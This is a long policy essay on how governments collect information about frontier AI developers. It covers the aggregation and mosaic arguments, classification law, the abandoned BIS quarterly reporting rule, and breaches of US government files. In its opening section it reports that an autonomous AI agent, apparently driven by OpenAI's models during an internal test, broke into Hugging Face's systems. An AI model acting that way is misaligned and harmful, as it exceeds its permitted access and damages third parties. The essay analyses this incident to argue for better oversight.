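# Information about frontier AI developers as a national security asset: collection, foreign access and export-control practice

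## What governments collect about AI developers and why the whole is more sensitive than the parts

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2023, several governments have asked these companies how much computing power a training run uses, what a model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, how well the company guards the model, and what has gone wrong. Officials want these facts, known as developer information, because little of what happens inside the companies is public. A file that gathers them in one place would also help a foreign intelligence service, so the agency that holds it (its custodian) has to protect something that did not exist before.

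According to Tam's survey of the American rules, *United States*, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents since January 2026. Every quarter, they also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). New York and the European Union impose related duties. Several bills in Congress would add audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but none had become law as of November 2026.

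Proposals go further than the statutes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a central database of frontier models, covering each model's size, architecture, training data, computing power and test results, and the security standards that protect its key components. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). An attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has strengthened the demand for disclosure. The company announced on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had driven the attack during an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident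 Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger duties to share information.

### Weights, know-how and developer information

Discussions of foreign theft often run together three things that a rival state would value for different reasons.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A foreign state that stole a copy would avoid spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the theft could erase years of technological advantage. Many safeguards are part of the weights, so the thief could also remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, says China could also use a stolen model to improve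 its tools for cyber operations against American infrastructure, help with AI research, and transfer the model's abilities to smaller, cheaper ones, which would get round US limits on chip sales. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

Know-how is the knowledge of how to make the weights: training methods, data choices, and the record of what failed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the most valuable know-how algorithmic secrets. These secrets help a developer train strong models with fewer resources or reach new abilities, and companies increasingly leave them unpublished for commercial reasons. The same paper says that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights. Stolen weights lose value as newer models come out, but a good training method also helps with later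 models, and it helps most where chips are scarce. Know-how is hard to secure because employees remember it and discuss it in office messages. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed design details, and 2024 criminal charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets.

A foreign intelligence service would use information about AI developers to learn where to look, what to take first and which defences to expect. Nobody can run a model with this information, and only its most technical passages would help anyone train one.

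Charnock and colleagues sort the information that companies should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and they consider what each could give away. Figures on how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, and rivals can learn of a new training run well before release from details of a model's family. An account of usage can reveal where in the training process a company uses its own models. A description of safeguards, the monitors and filters that catch specific violations, could show an attacker what to evade, and details of anti-theft measures carry the same risk. Descriptions of alignment practices, which shape a model's general behaviour, seldom point to a particular weakness. Charnock and colleagues think most of these risks are manageable if the public gets summaries and regulators get the detail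 through secure channels. That may well be right, but regulators would then hold the most sensitive information, so the remedy depends on how well they guard it.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, examines what the British and American AI safety institutes could safely share with their counterparts abroad. Leaked test results could steer a rival towards lines of research that it had not thought promising. Testers' methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse the model. Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies could expose the companies' weak points and raise the risk of theft. Thurnherr therefore puts incident reports and unpublished test results for unreleased models in the same top tier of sensitivity as model weights. Definitions of an incident and lessons on running an institute go in the bottom tier,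 to be shared by default.

One example of the more sensitive information is an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on security at the leading laboratories. It covered weaknesses at every level of model development, including attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025). In full detail, such findings would amount to a list of targets, even though they contain no weights or training methods.

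The categories overlap. A regulator who asks for a full description of a training pipeline is collecting know-how, and testers who examine a model before release may need access to the model itself.

### The aggregation argument

Most single entries in an oversight file are dull. A newspaper might report the number of employees with access to an internal model, or the month in which a training run began, without much consequence. The aggregation argument holds that a collection of such facts can be more sensitive than any of them alone. Each fact by itself does too little harm, if any, to be worth protecting, but some are related, so a reader who has several can infer a further fact that none of them contains and that would do harm in the wrong hands. A file that brings these facts together spares an adversary the work of searching, matching and checking. On this argument, the file therefore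 needs stronger protection than its entries.

In a hypothetical case, a building permit gives the address of a data centre, and a quarterly report shows that most of its computing power goes to one unreleased model. A test summary records that this model finds software flaws better than anything on the market, and a security questionnaire shows that the site will not get new access controls until spring. Someone who holds all four documents knows which building to attack, what is inside it and how long the weakness in its security will last.

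The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the US rules for classified information, which the government has formally judged harmful to national security if disclosed and which only cleared people may see. Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal.

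Those standards have four parts:

- An official with classification authority must make the decision.
- The US government must own or control the information, or it must have come into being by or for the government.
- The subject must fall within one of eight categories. For AI the likely ones are scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations.
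- The official must be able to identify or describe damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. Ordinary damage makes the information Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and exceptionally grave damage makes it Top Secret.

Because of the condition about ownership and control, the order ordinarily does not cover a company's own internal file, however revealing. Once an agency has built a file from the reports of several companies, it may consider whether to classify that file.

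Courts have considered a similar idea, called the mosaic theory, in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The Department of Justice's guide to the act treats compilation and the mosaic theory as related but distinct. Compilation concerns items that the government itself has put together, while the mosaic theory also covers what an adversary could learn by combining a government record with public material. The Supreme Court accepted the mosaic reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985, explaining that a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the wider context.

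The D.C. Circuit accepted a mosaic argument in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). Public interest groups had asked for the names of everyone the government detained while investigating the September 11, 2001 attacks. A lower court ordered the release of the names and held that the mosaic theory could justify secrecy only for classified material. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed. They reasoned that a single name might be innocuous, but that terrorist groups could use a complete list to piece together a picture of the investigation, including its geographic focus, and to work out which of their members the government had missed. The plaintiffs replied that terrorist groups probably already knew who was in custody, and that officials had themselves released some of the names. The majority rejected both arguments because a full official list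 would confirm what an adversary only suspected, and the few names already released did not amount to that list.

Being complete and official can thus make a compilation more sensitive than the scattered facts it contains. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) quotes US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that recognised both qualities as possible grounds for classifying a compilation. The same reasoning applies to a regulator's file on frontier AI developers. A foreign analyst can already make good guesses about much of what the file would hold, but with the file itself, the analyst could see which guesses were right and which companies they had overlooked.

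### Objections and replies

Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thought most uses of the argument were mistaken. If every item is unclassified, an adversary can collect and assemble them without any spying, so classifying the government's own compilation protects nothing. If a compilation does reveal a secret, he argued, officials should have classified one of the key items in the first place. He made an exception for compilations to which the compiler adds substance, for instance through expert selection or comment. The same study gives an example of how hard it is to draw a line. If officials treat the location of one missile silo as unclassified and the locations of all 500 as classified, it is unclear how they should treat a list of 23 silos, or of 499.

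This objection is strong when anyone can look up the facts. Most information about developers is different, because companies supply much of it in confidence, and an adversary would have to steal the separate items from one company after another. Quist also accepted that a link between two items can be secret even when the items are not, which is close to what section 1.7(e) requires.

The standard critique of the mosaic theory is David Pozen's 2005 article in the Yale Law Journal. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen said that the reasoning has no natural limit, because almost any fact becomes more dangerous when combined with some other fact. He said it is also nearly impossible to rebut, because it concerns what unknown adversaries might do in ways that nobody can specify, so officials with a weak case for secrecy have a strong incentive to use it. His worst example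 was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings without considering what any one of them might reveal. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) similarly notes that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but that people usually use it as an argument for secrecy, which needs more support than the general truth that facts can reveal more together than separately.

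Secrecy also has drawbacks. Judge David Tatel, dissenting in the detainee case, argued that the public had an interest in how the government ran its investigation, especially because the groups had offered ample evidence of official wrongdoing (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court withholds detainee names*, 2003).

The main reply to all this is that intelligence officials, unlike judges, see the whole picture, as the Supreme Court put it in *Sims*. The D.C. Circuit added that the exemption before it called for a prediction of harm, which counterterrorism officials were better placed than judges to make. Pozen agreed that courts should defer but said they should still conduct their own review. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter had asked for summary statistics on the use of search warrants with delayed notice. The court examined the mosaic claim itself, found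 it too weak and ordered the release. At the time of the interview, this was the only freedom-of-information case in which such a claim had failed.

Defenders can also point to limits in the Obama administration's order. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need to. People with authorised access may challenge a decision internally. These constraints are real but operate mostly inside government. The rule on doubt creates no right that a court can enforce, and people without access cannot dispute the contents of a file they may not read. This problem already affects AI, because the benchmark that brings a model under the federal testing framework of 2026 is secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* asks how a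 developer or a member of Congress could then tell what makes a model subject to review.

Section 1.7(e) does suggest a fair test, if officials take its wording seriously. Someone has to state the association that the file reveals and the individual items do not, such as "These sites hold the strongest unreleased models and lack a certain protection." Pozen's criticism applies in full to a claim like "An adversary might find a use for this," which names no association.

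### How export control differs from collection

Export control is the usual legal means of keeping sensitive technology from rivals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a control list of dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. The list covers goods, software and "technology", which here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons. Whether an exporter needs a licence, meaning government permission for the transfer, depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use. Many listed items can go to close allies without a licence.

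If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule matters to AI companies because a double-digit percentage of their researchers are Chinese nationals, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security.

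Export controls generally do not cover technology that is available to the public without restriction, for example in a journal or on an open website, so people can send it abroad without a licence. Fundamental research intended for publication gets similar treatment. The exceptions mainly concern encryption.

Export control restricts transfers. The developer keeps its file, no new copy is made, and anyone who wilfully sends controlled material without permission faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Information collection, by contrast, calls for a transfer from the company to the state, which leaves a second copy on systems the developer does not run, where people it did not hire can see it. A US developer that sends its security plan to a US agency has exported nothing, so it needs no licence, and a licensing rule would not keep intruders out of the agency's network afterwards.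 Licensing also assesses each transfer separately, even though an oversight file grows with every report.

The government's copy of a developer's information may change how companies behave. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which deals with monitoring through AI chips, warns that hostile actors might exploit reporting channels to reach sensitive information. It adds that fear of leaks could push developers to work faster, to stay ahead of whatever escapes. The paper presents this effect on developers as conjecture, but intruders have stolen sensitive files from US agencies, including in 2015, 2023 and 2024.

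### Classified and confidential business information

The legal status of the government's copy determines who may read it. Companies submit most of their reports as confidential business information, which is unclassified but which agencies may not publish. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from release. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the exemption has applied at least where the company keeps the information private and the agency has promised to do the same.

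Officials who need unclassified information about AI developers for their work can generally read it without a security clearance, often on an ordinary office network. Depending on the statute under which it was collected, an agency may also share it with contractors, other agencies or congressional committees. Agencies mark some of it as controlled unclassified information, which imposes handling rules but does not require a clearance. To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, granted after a background investigation, as well as a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular material. Agencies keep classified information on separate networks and in approved rooms.

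The penalty for a leak also depends heavily on the kind of information disclosed. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without authority faces a fine, up to one year in prison and the loss of their job. Unauthorised disclosure of national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, and delivering it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. The gap is narrower when the leaker acts for another state, because the Economic Espionage Act provides for up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, whether or not the secrets are classified.

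Neither the rules for confidential business information nor classification suits an aggregated file on AI developers very well. The business information rules mainly address commercial harm, such as a competitor reading a company's plans, and have no equivalent of section 1.7(e). A file on ten companies therefore gets the same protection as a file on one until an official with the authority to classify it does so. Classification protects the file better but excludes people who could use it, including state regulators, outside evaluators and much of the developers' own staff. Besides the foreign nationals, many AI researchers would struggle to get a clearance, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. An engineer who reported a weakness to the government might then be unable to read what the government concluded from it.

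## The US rule that would have required quarterly reports, 2023 to 2025

The United States started collecting this kind of information in 2023. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require AI developers to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had finished the rule that would have required quarterly reports. The proposed rule is still worth reading because BIS explained in it what it wanted to know and why, and asked the public how to keep the answers safe.

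The order applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts obtain biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The order also applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, which is a group of networked machines that can train a model together. They had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

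### From a survey to a standing duty

BIS began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Later complaints by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024), a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, indicate that the survey covered benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that BIS asked when a company would pause development and whether outside evaluators had judged its models fit for release.

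On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with reports every quarter. The text, in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily record of rules and notices, names two activities that would trigger the duty:

- A training run that uses more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.
- Acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits per second.

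Training consists largely of steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, and the proposal counted each step as two operations. A company that counted each as one would halve its total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would fall below the threshold. BIS also departed from the order's definition of a cluster. The order had set the network speed at 100 gigabits per second and covered only machines in a single data centre, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a comment from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

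Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company emails BIS a notice of any covered activity that is under way or that it plans for the next six months.
2. BIS sends the company questions, which it must answer within 30 days.
3. If a filing is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the company has seven days, though it can ask for more.
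4. A company that has reported once and then has nothing to report must confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it can stop.

BIS's questions had to cover four topics. The first was current and planned training, including the physical and digital protection of the training process. The second was who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response. The fourth was any other information that bore on safety, reliability or national security. BIS could also ask about other topics, because the questions "may not be limited to" these four.

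BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. SIIA said its members' experience suggested the survey would take much longer.

### What two reports reveal together

Suppose a company reports a training run of exactly 10^26 operations, and BIS also has a report showing that the cluster it will use has a top speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, the run would take a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. The Future of Life Institute made the same calculation in a footnote and gave 11 days.

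Real clusters never run at their theoretical maximum for long, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. If the company gets 40% of the maximum, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the effective speed is 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would take 23 days at 50% and 39 days at 30%.

Neither report contains this figure, and a reader couldn't work out how long a run will last from its size alone, or from the speed of a cluster without knowing what work the company has given it. Someone who had both reports and the planned starting date could estimate when the run would end to within about a week. That date would be valuable to a thief, since weights copied halfway through training are worth much less than finished ones. The cluster report would also show where the finished weights were likely to be. Together, the reports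 therefore reveal the kind of specific association that section 1.7(e) of the classification order requires.

The estimate has limits because a company may use only part of a cluster, and runs fail and restart. Developers also usually spend more time refining a model after the main run, so the end of the run is not the release date. A company with several clusters would have to say which one it was using. Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities too. BIS cited a public tracker of large models when it wrote that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But such trackers mostly cover models that companies have already announced, whereas the notices would have covered companies' plans.

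Companies would have filed a notice every three months covering the next six, so a run planned for September would normally have appeared in both the April and July notices. A reader comparing the two could have seen which projects had slipped and which had grown. With notices from up to 15 companies, the reader could also have compared the whole industry's training plans for the next half-year.

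### Four reasons for asking

BIS tied each of its reasons for collecting the information to the defence industry. The first concerned supply. BIS argued that defence companies would need to build the most capable models into military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, because other countries were already trying to do so. To decide whether to stimulate development, the government needed to know how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, and what the models were like. A yearly count with approximate sizes and dates would have been enough for this purpose. Companies would not have needed to describe how they secured their model weights, and for most industrial planning a computing cluster's region would be as useful as its exact location.

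BIS was also concerned about reliability. A model that behaves unpredictably inside a weapon or a vehicle could kill someone, so BIS wanted to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them. This justifies asking for test results, at least for models that a defence supplier might use. But the supplier could ask for those results in its contract, and developers have no results to report for training runs they haven't started. BIS's better argument was that it wanted to know whether the industry as a whole was producing safe products. It would need comparable results from every developer to judge that, and separate contracts would be unlikely to provide them.

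BIS reasoned that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and that the government could not rely on a model without knowing how well it would resist such attacks. It therefore asked about each company's cybersecurity measures, resources and practices. An official cannot judge a company's defences without details that would also help a thief if they leaked. An independent assessor could instead certify that a company met a set standard, which would tell the government much of what it wanted to know while revealing less detail. But certificates would not show that several companies shared the same weakness, which is probably the best argument for collecting descriptions centrally.

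BIS's concern about hostile use is the strongest argument for detailed reports. It wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries and non-state groups that might use these models to develop weapons. It therefore asked for tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, used software tools to influence real or virtual events, or could copy and spread itself. A pass or fail result alone would be of little use in planning a defence. Officials would need to know what the model could do, how reliably, and how soon others might have something similar, which is also a reason for the six months' notice. They would seldom need the testers' exact prompts, which are the part of a test report most open to misuse.

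None of the four reasons supports an open-ended list of questions. According to Bullock's 2024 analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

### Why BIS used a defence-production law

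The emphasis on the defence industry is probably due largely to the statute on which the rule was based. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the proposal, it said the information would be vital for making AI safe, reliable, resistant to cyberattacks and hard for adversaries to misuse. But BIS has no general power to regulate AI safety. The order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law under which the President can ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information from any person, by regulation or subpoena, to administer the act, including for studies of what industry can produce. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

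Export-control law would have suited the rule poorly because it covers only transfers. A company that trains a model in Texas and does not release it to any foreign national does not apply for an export licence, so BIS would have had no application in which to ask its questions. Section 705 does not require a transfer, so it covers a company that is only planning a training run. BIS used export controls in January 2025 for a separate restriction on model weights, with the same kind of computing threshold, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's commentary *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

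The two areas of law still overlapped in practice. SIIA thought BIS was given the job in large part because of its experience with export controls, and the proposed rule took its definition of "knowledge" from the export regulations. BIS also planned to collect the reports under the paperwork approval it already had for industry surveys.

Critics said the government was stretching the act. Bullock explains that agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys that ended in a written assessment of an industry. BIS did one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The new rule had no end date, and BIS meant to use the answers for policy decisions as they arose. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the act was for emergencies and that the government shouldn't use it in normal times for purposes only loosely connected with defence production. President George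 H. W. Bush had already said in 1992, just after signing a renewal of the act, that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

Bullock thought the objection was a reasonable policy argument but a weak legal one. Nothing in section 705 limits a survey to a single occasion, and the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used the act well outside arms production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock added that a lawsuit would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule, and that none of the leading developers had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. This reading of the statute is persuasive, but no court tested it, because BIS never finished the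 rule.

### What section 705(d) protects

Section 705(d) bars the government from publishing or disclosing information collected under section 705 unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS's regulations treat everything companies submit in its surveys as confidential. A developer would therefore have had stronger confidentiality protection than the general rules on business information provide, covering its answers about security and testing as well as its trade secrets.

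The promise in Section 705(d) covers disclosure but not theft. The section sets no standard for encryption or networks and doesn't require staff to have a security clearance. It also leaves the President free to release the data. BIS surveys industries at the request of other agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, so some results are meant for readers outside BIS.

The maximum fine for breaching confidentiality is only $10,000, the same as for refusing to supply the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A fine of that size would hardly have mattered to the "well-resourced technology companies" that BIS expected to report. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would raise both maximums to $100,000. Neither amount would deter a foreign intelligence service, which is beyond the reach of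 such a fine.

### Where to keep the answers, and how much to collect

BIS acknowledged in the proposal that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Yet under the same proposal, companies would have sent their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address. BIS planned to specify the format of the detailed answers later, but even the notices would have listed training runs that companies had not made public.

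Both big trade groups objected to sending the reports by email. SIIA pointed out that senders often encrypt an attachment and email the password separately, so an intruder who got into the mailbox could find both. Hackers had stolen Commerce Department email in 2023. SIIA suggested a secure portal like the one through which software makers file security statements with CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency. It also wanted BIS to keep the data in an isolated environment, control access carefully, and restrict copying data out.

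The *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA) made similar requests and added that the rule itself should explain how BIS would protect the information. Companies could then judge the protection before relying on it, although a very detailed account would also help an attacker. CCIA also wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and SIIA asked BIS to say whether they would be. The ban in section 705(d) and the act's exemption for confidential business information probably covered most of the material already, but BIS could easily have added an explicit statement.

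Both groups also asked BIS to collect as little as possible. This is their only proposal that would still help if every other protection failed, because information BIS never collected can't be stolen from it. It also suits companies that would rather report less. SIIA argued that too much data would also make the collection less useful to BIS, and CCIA doubted that officials could review so much so quickly. Both wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA asked for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to respond and secure handling of the answers.

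The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to collect more. It proposed that companies report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week, that their staff have a confidential channel to BIS, and that red-team reports include anonymised profiles of the testers, anomalous results and all the raw data. It argued for raw data because averages can hide the highest results, which matter most for a catastrophic risk. For example, if 100 biologists found that a model made a biological weapon 10% easier to develop on average, ten of them might have found that it made development 20% easier and another ten that it made no difference.

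However, the raw data would include the testers' inputs and the model's outputs, which for a biology test could amount to detailed instructions for misuse. As a fallback, the institute proposed that companies that couldn't share raw data should at least report the range and distribution of results. That would show the ten high scores without the prompts that produced them, and it seems the better rule for a file that someone might steal.

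The institute also proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, down to the individual processors, and asked that developers report which hardware they used for each covered run. It estimated that a cluster with a tenth of the proposed threshold speed could complete a covered run in about three months, so much of the relevant hardware would have gone unreported. But the 29-day calculation depends on knowing which hardware a run used, and the registry would have let readers of the reports make that calculation for more clusters. None of the institute's five recommendations covered how the information would be stored.

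The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also favoured extra reports between quarters and a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders. It went further, proposing that BIS pass safety-critical information to other bodies and perhaps become a clearing house for it. The idea has merit, because a warning about a dangerous ability is of little use if it never reaches the people who can respond. But each new recipient would also have to protect the information on its own network, so the criteria IAPS proposed for deciding who should receive what would have mattered a great deal.

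The advocates of faster reporting had the better argument on timing. A company could decide on a training run above the reporting threshold on April 16, the day after a quarterly notice was due, and finish it by mid-May, two months before the next notice. If reports were due twice a year, the next notice would have come about five months after the run ended. But a prompt alert about an unexpected ability can be a page long, while most of the sensitive material was in the routine answers about security, training and test results. BIS could have accepted the industry's request for fewer and shorter routine reports and still required alerts within a week.

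### After the revocation

In October 2024 Bullock thought that BIS would probably adopt an amended version of the rule soon, and that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration changed the policy. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction on which the proposal was based. BIS never issued a final rule and does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, but its copy of the text dates from November 2024.

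BIS does not appear to have said publicly whether it kept, shared or destroyed the survey answers. Revoking the order did not in itself oblige BIS to delete anything, and federal agencies may generally destroy records only under an approved schedule, so it is safest to assume that the answers still exist. Much of their content has lost its value, since training plans from early 2024 concern models that newer ones have since replaced. Descriptions of physical security, or of how a company controls access to its weights, may have lost value more slowly.

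The Defense Production Act makes those answers confidential, so their protection did not end with the order. But most of the act is temporary, and Congress has to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four permanent provisions, and section 705, the confidentiality provision, is not among them. The act lapsed in October and November 2025 before Congress revived it, and it is uncertain how the lapse affected BIS's duty to protect information it already held. The Trade Secrets Act, which does not expire, would still have applied to leaks by officials.

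President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on September 3, 2026, that extended the government's defence-production powers, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The House bill that would raise the fines would also extend the act to 2031. As long as section 705 remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law from Congress.

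## When government files are stolen: the US breaches of 2015, 2023 and 2024

In 2015 the government disclosed the theft of millions of personnel and background-check files. In 2023 hackers got into the Commerce Secretary's email, 15 months before BIS proposed in September 2024 that AI companies email it their training plans. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a federal system that held chemical companies' descriptions of their own hazards and defences. Of the records in the three breached systems, these were the most similar to a file on AI developers, but investigators found no sign that the intruder took anything.

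### Personnel files and official email

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. In 2014 it also kept the records of background investigations for security clearances and sensitive jobs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, hackers reportedly got into OPM's systems with the login details of an employee at KeyPoint Government Solutions, a contractor that worked on these investigations.

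The hackers had a foothold in OPM's network by May 7, 2014. OPM was then monitoring a different attacker, which it had found in March. It expelled that attacker on May 27 without noticing the new foothold, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). In July and August the hackers copied the background investigation files. In October they moved on to an Interior Department data centre, and in December they took OPM's personnel records from it. On April 15, 2015, just over eleven months after the break-in, OPM noticed suspicious encrypted traffic and first learned of the breach, according to an official timeline reported in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015).

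The background files covered 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them were non-applicants, mostly the spouses or partners of applicants. The personnel records covered 4.2 million current and former employees. OPM first put the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen at 1.1 million, but the total was 5.6 million, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

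Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that hackers first entered OPM's systems in 2012 and that the government will probably never know what they touched during a period of about 17 months. They did take manuals and information about the design of OPM's computer systems. House investigators thought the earlier and later intrusions were probably connected. If so, the manuals may have helped the hackers find important files. A rival state could use a description of an AI company's security in the same way.

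James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM breach. China replied that such speculation was neither responsible nor scientific. Federal News Network reported that House investigators later attributed the theft discovered in 2015 to a hacking group called Deep Panda, based on the malware and methods used. The House Oversight Committee's report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had failed to act on repeated recommendations from the agency's inspector general.

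OPM had reportedly tried to take over Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' own database of people with clearances, and combine it with OPM's database. The agencies refused because they thought a combined system would be easier to hack. A combined file could have made the breach more damaging by helping a foreign service pick out undercover officers. American officials said the OPM intruders did not affect Scattered Castles, though they would not say whether anyone had linked the databases.

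In 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558 gained access to some of the Commerce Department's email through a security failure at Microsoft, the department's supplier. Microsoft's mail service recognises logged-in users by a digital token, which the company signs with a secret key. The group obtained a 2016 key that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts too. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, the group could have entered essentially any account on the service worldwide.

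The group broke into selected mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, 2023, because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed access logs and had written its own alerts for unusual mailbox activity. The Commerce Department had not bought those logs. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on June 23. The hackers had first reached its data 17 days earlier, and the department could not fully reconstruct what they had done.

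The board linked Storm-0558 to the Chinese government but blamed the group's success on a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intrusion happened, but by March 2024 it still did not know how the group had obtained the key. If an agency had kept AI companies' reports in such a mailbox, the group could have stolen them even if the agency's own computers were perfectly secure.

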